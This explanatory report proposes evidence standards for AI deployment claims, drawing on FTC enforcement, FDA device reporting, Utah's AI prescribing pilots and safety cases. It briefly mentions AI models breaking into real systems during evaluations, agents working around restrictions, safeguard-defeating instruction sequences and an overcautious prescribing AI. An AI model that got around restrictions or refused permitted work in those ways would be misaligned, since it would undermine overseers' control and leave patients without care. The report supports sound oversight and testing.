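The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against misleading accuracy claims for almost any product. Its long-standing policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The evidence required depends on factors such as the product, the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would expect. If a company advertises a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", it must have at least that much.

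This rule makes enforcement much easier, because the FTC doesn't have to measure the product's true error rate. It can ask for the company's evidence and act if there isn't enough. For Pieces Technologies, the first question would be whether the company had checked anything like the 300,000 summaries needed to support its advertised rate.

In 2025 the FTC applied the policy to Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

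According to the FTC, the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, but Workado sold the tool for much wider use. Because of the spectrum effect, a high score on academic writing wouldn't have justified a claim about blog posts. The settlement barred Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It also required the company to keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

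The FTC usually acts only after customers have relied on a claim, and it can pursue only a few companies at a time. The rule may also encourage vagueness, because a company that advertises a 2% error rate must be able to support that number, while a claim like "more reliable than ever" gives the FTC much less to check. Medical regulators avoid this problem for the tests they review by requiring accuracy data even from companies that would rather not advertise any.

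The FTC has since turned to the largest developers. On 14 October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported. A person familiar with the investigation said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to the summary in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

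Incident records and marketing materials together would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew, though a demand for documents isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

### Reports of failures

Even a thorough review before release will miss some faults, so medical regulators also collect reports of failures. In the US, manufacturers must tell FDA when they receive complaints of malfunctions, serious injuries or deaths associated with their devices. Hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Many of these reports go into MAUDE, a public database that other hospitals can search.

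Reports can change what FDA asks for in later reviews. Biotin, a vitamin some people take in high doses, can distort the results of certain blood tests. Schuck notes that FDA began asking manufacturers to test for this and worked with them on warnings in the labelling. Anthropic similarly added a new kind of cybersecurity exercise to its evaluations after its models broke into real systems.

Public reports are still far from complete. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices published in 18 European countries, and found no report for 22 of the 43 AI devices that manufacturers later recalled. Some of these recalls may have followed problems the manufacturers found themselves. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problems concerned how people used the device, which testing the software alone would be unlikely to reveal.

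Errors in AI-written text may be even harder to detect from complaints. Suppose a product writes 100,000 summaries a month, 2% contain an error, and doctors notice and report one error in 100. The developer receives complaints about only 20 of the 2,000 errors. If complaints fell to 10 the next month, the product might have improved, or doctors might have checked less often.

An AI developer can often do better than wait for complaints, by checking its software's outputs itself. The maker of an antibody test doesn't see the results clinics get with it, but a company that runs its software on its own servers may be able to keep the outputs if its customers agree. It could have doctors check 1,000 random summaries each month. If they found errors in 20, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, and the estimate wouldn't depend on how many people had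 complained.

Reporting rules for AI are newer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law creates a database like MAUDE, where the public can search individual reports. A hospital that discovers a dangerous error in its AI software has no similar way to find out whether others have seen it.

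An AI model can be much easier to withdraw than a medical test. In 2020 the FDA could remove an antibody test from its website, but the kits clinics had already bought stayed on their shelves. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone at once, but a developer that has published a model for download can't recall the copies.

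## An evidence standard for deployment decisions

A hospital, developer or regulator deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs to know how much evidence is enough. FDA ties the amount to the harm a wrong result could do, and the standard proposed here does the same. No regulator has adopted this standard. Most of its parts come from FDA's guidance, STARD-AI and QUADAS-3, but the exact cut-offs are matters of judgement.

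### Three levels of consequence

At the low level, an error wastes time or a little money and the user can correct it, as when software recommends a film that isn't in the catalogue. At the serious level, an error can damage someone's health, finances or freedom, but people have a chance to catch it before it does. At the severe level, a failure could kill someone before anybody can step in, harm many people at once or cause irreversible harm.

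The level applies to each use of a model, not to the model as a whole. Software that drafts hospital summaries for doctors to read is at the serious level. If the same software ordered drugs without anyone checking, it would be at the severe level. A general-purpose model can be at the low level for planning holidays and at the severe level for sharing its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

Each column of the table adds to the demands of the column before it.

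| | Low | Serious | Severe or irreversible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The use, the error rate and what the rate is divided by | A definition of a severe error, the intended users and cases, and the number of declined requests | The failures testers looked for, and the results that would stop the release, both written down before testing | Nobody can interpret a rate without knowing what it counts |
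| Test cases | A description of where they came from | A random or consecutive sample of real cases, with separate rates for groups likely to differ | Deliberate attempts to cause failures, and models with planted flaws | A test without hard cases makes a system look better than it is |
| Reference standard | An answer key or one reviewer | Two experts who don't know which system wrote the answer, and a third to settle disagreements | Evidence of what happens in real use, such as a trial, where researchers can get it safely | A mistake in the standard becomes a mistake in the score |
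| Judge calibration | People check a few dozen verdicts | People check random samples of both flagged and cleared answers | Sensitivity for each kind of flaw, with the decision based on the lowest | Errors that the judge misses otherwise go uncounted |
| Configuration | Version and test date | The exact product customers will get, and a plan for retesting it after changes | Every route by which people could reach the model, including without its safeguards | A different set-up can have a different error rate |
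| Confidence bound | A 95% interval | A 95% upper bound below the advertised rate | A 99% upper bound where testers can count failures, and a safety case where they can't | A small test can look good by luck |
| Independent check | Published counts, so that anyone can recalculate the rate | An outside group rechecks a sample of answers before the company advertises the rate | An outside group with full access and the right to publish, and someone other than the developer who can stop the release | The developer gains from a good result |
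| Monitoring | A way to report errors | A random sample every month, and an error rate at which the company withdraws the product | Continuous monitoring, and a rehearsed way to switch the system off | Some faults appear only in use |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The requirements in the low column are little more than honest labelling, and most developers could meet them with records they already have. The stricter confidence bound in the severe column also requires less extra testing than one might expect. If testers find no failures, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.6, so they need roughly 50% more cases.

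### A hospital summary tool

Suppose a company claims that its software makes a severe error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 hospital summaries. An LLM judge reads 6,300 summaries and flags 400. Clinicians review all 400, along with a random sample of 600 from the 5,900 that the judge cleared.

| Judge's verdict | Summaries | Reviewed by clinicians | Severe errors found | Further severe errors the data can't exclude |
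|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 2 | 0 |
| Cleared | 5,900 | 600 | 0 | Up to 29 |
| All | 6,300 | 1,000 | 2 | Up to 29 |

The company might divide 2 by 6,300 and report a rate of 0.03%, about a third of the advertised limit. It might even have chosen 6,300 because two severe errors in that many fully checked summaries would give a 95% upper bound of almost exactly 0.1%, just enough to support the claim.

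But the clinicians read only 1,000 of the summaries. By the rule of three, 600 clean summaries show only that the error rate among cleared summaries is probably below 0.5%. At that limit, the 5,900 cleared summaries would contain 29 severe errors. Adding the two that the clinicians found makes 31, so the upper bound for the whole batch is about 0.5%, five times the claimed rate.

The software may still be as good as the company believes, but much worse software could easily have produced the same data. If the cleared summaries contained 20 severe errors, the clinicians would have had about a 12% chance of finding none of them in a sample of 600. In that case, the judge would have caught only 2 of the 22 severe errors.

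To bring the bound for the cleared summaries down to 0.1%, clinicians would have to review about 3,000 of them and find no errors. The two known errors already use up almost a third of the permitted rate, so the number to review rises to about 4,100. This calculation treats the two errors as an exact measure of what the judge will flag in future. If the company also allowed for chance in that count, clinicians would have to read nearly the whole batch.

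The calculation assumes that clinicians notice every severe error they read. If they notice four out of five, 600 clean summaries exclude only rates above about 0.6%. The possibility of missed errors is one reason the table specifies two reviewers.

The company could do the extra reading, or it could advertise a severe error rate below 1 in 200, which the data roughly support. A hospital with 2,000 stays a month could then expect up to 10 severe errors a month instead of 2.

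Whether the claim holds is a separate question from whether the hospital should use the software. If doctors at the hospital make severe errors in 0.8% of the summaries they write, software with a rate below 0.5% would be an improvement. If the doctors' rate is 0.2%, the hospital can't yet tell whether the software would be better. The company should therefore have the same reviewers check a sample of summaries that doctors wrote, without telling the reviewers whether a doctor or the software wrote each one.

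### Evidence from staged release

A company can collect some of this evidence while people use the product, if checks start strict and loosen as results come in. Utah is testing this approach by allowing AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions under doctors' oversight (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

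Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with an app, which produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The pilot has three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The table's last column shows the error rate that each stage could rule out with 95% confidence if doctors found no errors. This assumes that each patient gets one prescription and that the 500 patients include the first 100.

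| Stage | Doctors' checks | Error rate excluded if they find none |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Above 3.0% |
| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Above 0.6%, after all 500 |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Above 3.0%, for a month with 1,000 prescriptions |

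The stages limit the harm as well as measuring it. An AI with a true error rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without an error. If it did, the next 400 patients would receive about 12 wrong prescriptions, and doctors would normally see each one within a week. If the company released the app to 100,000 people at once, about 3,000 would receive a wrong prescription.

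The third stage is more likely to catch a large deterioration than a small one. If 10 of a month's 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have a 35% chance of including none of the errors.

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet targets that include 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve each move in writing. If doctors agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 11%. If they agreed with 475 of 500, it could still be as high as 7%. Some disagreements will be differences of opinion, so the company should publish how often its two doctors disagree with each other. For some patients, doctors could write their own plan before seeing the AI's, which would show whether they are too ready to accept the AI's plan.

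The target of no serious adverse events is a weak test of rare harm. If a treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, a pilot with 500 patients would have only about a 5% chance of seeing one. This matters less for acne, which Nolla chose because it considers the treatment low risk and backed by decades of evidence. The pilot mainly has to show whether the AI chooses well among familiar treatments. A similar pilot for a new drug would need far more patients.

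The state's terms also address some matters that sample sizes can't. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla, runs for 12 months and restricts the company to the services in its proposal. Nolla must share data with the state and with state-vetted auditors. It can't advertise the agreement as an endorsement, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

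### What Utah's first pilot found

Utah started an earlier pilot in January 2026, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Finding no errors in the first 250 would rule out an error rate above 1.2% with 95% confidence, and finding none in all 1,250 would rule out a rate above 0.24%.

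Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes the requirement as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would be much stronger than 250 in total, because an AI that handles blood pressure tablets well might still handle antidepressants badly. If 250 reviews were spread evenly over ten classes, each class would have 25, which could only exclude error rates above 11%.

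In the pilot's first five months, doctors rechecked only the disagreements. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

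Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91 and the second accepted about 6 of the other 9. Nobody reported what a second doctor would have thought of the 91. If a second doctor had questioned 5% of those, both doctors would have accepted only about 86 of the 100. The 91% is the better figure to quote, and the state could improve on it by sending a random sample of the accepted renewals to a second doctor.

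In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, Utah officials reported that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful, but the doctors and the AI could all be missing the same thing. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more renewals, but moving the cut-off would also approve some cases that a doctor should have seen. The evidence from the cautious version doesn't cover the new approvals, so doctors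 should review every newly approved kind of case before the company relies on the old agreement rate.

TechTarget also reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes its product substantially after the first approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, which it left out for safety reasons.

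Running the pilot in phases has made the state cautious about giving the AI more freedom. In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It promised that the second phase would begin only after the AI had shown consistent safety in the first. Seven months in, the pilot was still in the first phase.

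An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents but says it is too soon for firm conclusions. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Starting them in the first phase would be better, since a state can't judge how much risk is worth taking without knowing whether patients gain anything. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

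### Other proposals

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasises approval before sale. Drug companies have a strong reason to follow the rules because they can't sell a drug without approval, whereas a large technology company can budget for fines. The institute also wants evidence that AI systems work, as well as that they are safe, so that people can weigh the benefits against the risks. The proposed standard lets an outsider stop a release only at the severe level, because at lower levels a company can usually correct a mistake before it does more harm than a long review would.

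In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Aboy and Minssen draw lessons from medical devices. Before a device is sold, bench tests, performance standards and clinical studies establish a baseline. Data from real use then help the manufacturer keep the device safe and improve it. The first seven rows of the table mostly concern the baseline, and the last concerns real use.

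In the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues), law professor Timo Minssen suggested that continued testing could raise or lower a device's risk category as evidence accumulates. The proposed levels instead depend on how bad an error would be, not how often errors happen, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous when it comes from software that rarely makes mistakes. A good record can justify checking the software less often, but not moving it to a lower level.

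Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes monitoring AI medical devices already in use whose outputs vary unpredictably and could harm patients, and leaving the rest to existing safety procedures. Manufacturers of some devices would repeat their original tests at increasingly long intervals. For others, hospitals would send summary data to a shared registry, where an unusual result at one hospital would stand out.

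Pooling hospitals' results would make a demanding claim much easier to test. If 20 hospitals each checked 150 random summaries and found no severe errors, together they could exclude an average rate above 0.1%. The original test data are less useful on their own, because they can't show whether a hospital's patients have changed. Paragon allows for further tests on hospitals' own data, but participation is voluntary, and the hospitals with the weakest checks may be least likely to join.

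These measures don't necessarily show whether people are better off. In the podcast from Sullivan and colleagues, Chad Atalla of Microsoft Research said that AI has no equivalent of a Phase 3 trial, the large randomised study that drug companies run before approval. Atalla doesn't think every model could wait for one and would like long studies to run in the background instead. He noted that people took a long time to understand how social media affects mental health. Background studies seem reasonable for low and serious uses, but at the severe level they would often come too late.

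### Safety cases

Safety cases come from industries where engineers can't measure the accident rate by waiting for accidents. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The author starts with a specific claim, divides it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it through a website won't substantially help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, that safeguards would block the relevant requests, or that staff would detect a dangerous user in time. Each argument needs its own test, and the other rows of the table apply to those tests. For example, estimating how many dangerous requests a safeguard blocks requires representative attempts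 and a reference standard for what counts as dangerous.

A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, which a single error rate can't do. It also requires the developer to write down assumptions that a reviewer can challenge. The most important is often that protections fail independently. Suppose each of three protections has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance of something that defeats all three at once, such as a thief copying the model and running it elsewhere, that figure rises to about 5.1%. Improving any one protection would then make almost no difference.

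A long and well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A developer that has already announced a release date might make the same assumption about its system, so the reviewers should include people whose job is to argue that the system is unsafe, with enough time and access to do it properly.

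### Cost, small companies and delay

Reviewing enough summaries to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 could cost $150,000. This assumes that two doctors, each paid $200 an hour, both read the 400 flagged summaries and 4,100 of the cleared ones, which would take 750 hours in total at five minutes a summary. In the first year, the cost would be about 13 cents a summary for a company that produces 1.2 million summaries a year and $2.50 for one that produces 60,000.

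This standard favours large firms, because the number of cases needed depends on the claim, not the size of the company. Minssen made a similar complaint about medical devices, where trials for high-risk products can take years and cost millions of dollars, and even low-risk products can face disproportionate paperwork. Paragon adds that expensive oversight favours rich hospitals over poorer ones.

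Small companies could share the cost of a secret set of test cases with expert answers, as antibody test makers did with the government's panel of blood samples. They could also pool results from several customers, or begin with a modest claim. A company that finds no severe errors in 300 randomly chosen summaries can honestly advertise a severe error rate below 1%, and can advertise a lower rate as it grows and gathers more evidence. It will still take longer than a large competitor to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, but letting it advertise that rate before it has the evidence would mislead hospitals.

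Independent checks need staff too. Utah told its licensing board that it had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* asks volunteers to assess proposals of 20 to 50 pages within about a week. That may be enough time to spot a missing safeguard, but nobody could recheck several hundred AI decisions in that time. A state that wanted the proposed independent check would have to pay for it, or charge the companies a fee and choose the reviewers itself.

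Minssen noted that patients may suffer when rules keep useful technology from them. At the serious level, though, the standard mostly delays claims rather than products. A hospital can start using the summary software while doctors check every draft, as long as the company advertises no more than its data support. With 2,000 stays a month, doctors would check 3,000 summaries in about six weeks as part of their ordinary work. Busy doctors miss errors, so someone should recheck a few hundred of the approved summaries, chosen at random.

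At the severe level, the standard would sometimes delay a product that turns out to be harmless, and people would lose its benefits in the meantime. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor who studies the FDA, said in the podcast that the agency shortens some of these waits for drugs by accepting early signs of success, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. He thinks companies should then have to follow up. AI developers could use early signs in the same way for systems they can withdraw, but follow-up is of little use once they have published a model for anyone to download.

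### Where the standard cannot reach

The standard counts wrong outputs, so it can miss harm from correct ones. If software writes excellent summaries for ten years, young doctors may never learn to write their own, and checking a monthly sample of the software's summaries would not reveal that loss of skill.

Catastrophes are too rare for their rate to be measured by counting. Suppose a developer examined a million random conversations with a model and established that none had contributed to a catastrophe. The 95% upper bound on the rate would still be about three in a million. At a billion conversations a week, that would allow up to 3,000 conversations a week that contribute to a catastrophe. Years of use without a catastrophe are also weak evidence. If ten models had each been in use for three years without one, the 95% upper bound would be almost 10% per model per year. Even that bound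 may not apply to the next model, which may have abilities that none of the ten had.

Random samples are a particularly poor guide to deliberate misuse. A sequence of instructions that defeats a safeguard might turn up by chance once in ten billion requests, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every request and share it.

Developers can count less serious events that might precede a catastrophe, such as an AI agent working around a restriction. If agents did this in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a sample of 30,000 runs would probably include some cases. At that rate, 100 million runs a year would produce 10,000 such events. If one in 1,000 of them led to a catastrophe, there would be ten catastrophes a year, but if one in a million did, there would be one a century. Nobody has data to choose between those rates. Counting the events is still worthwhile, because a sudden increase would be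 a reason to stop and investigate.

For risks like these, the developer has to rely on a safety case, whose weakest steps will rest on expert judgement. The developer can also limit the harm from a failure without knowing how likely the failure is. For example, it can test a model's hacking skills on computers with no physical connection to the internet, keep the model on its own servers, or require a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible. Testers can check whether these barriers work by trying to get past them, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened.
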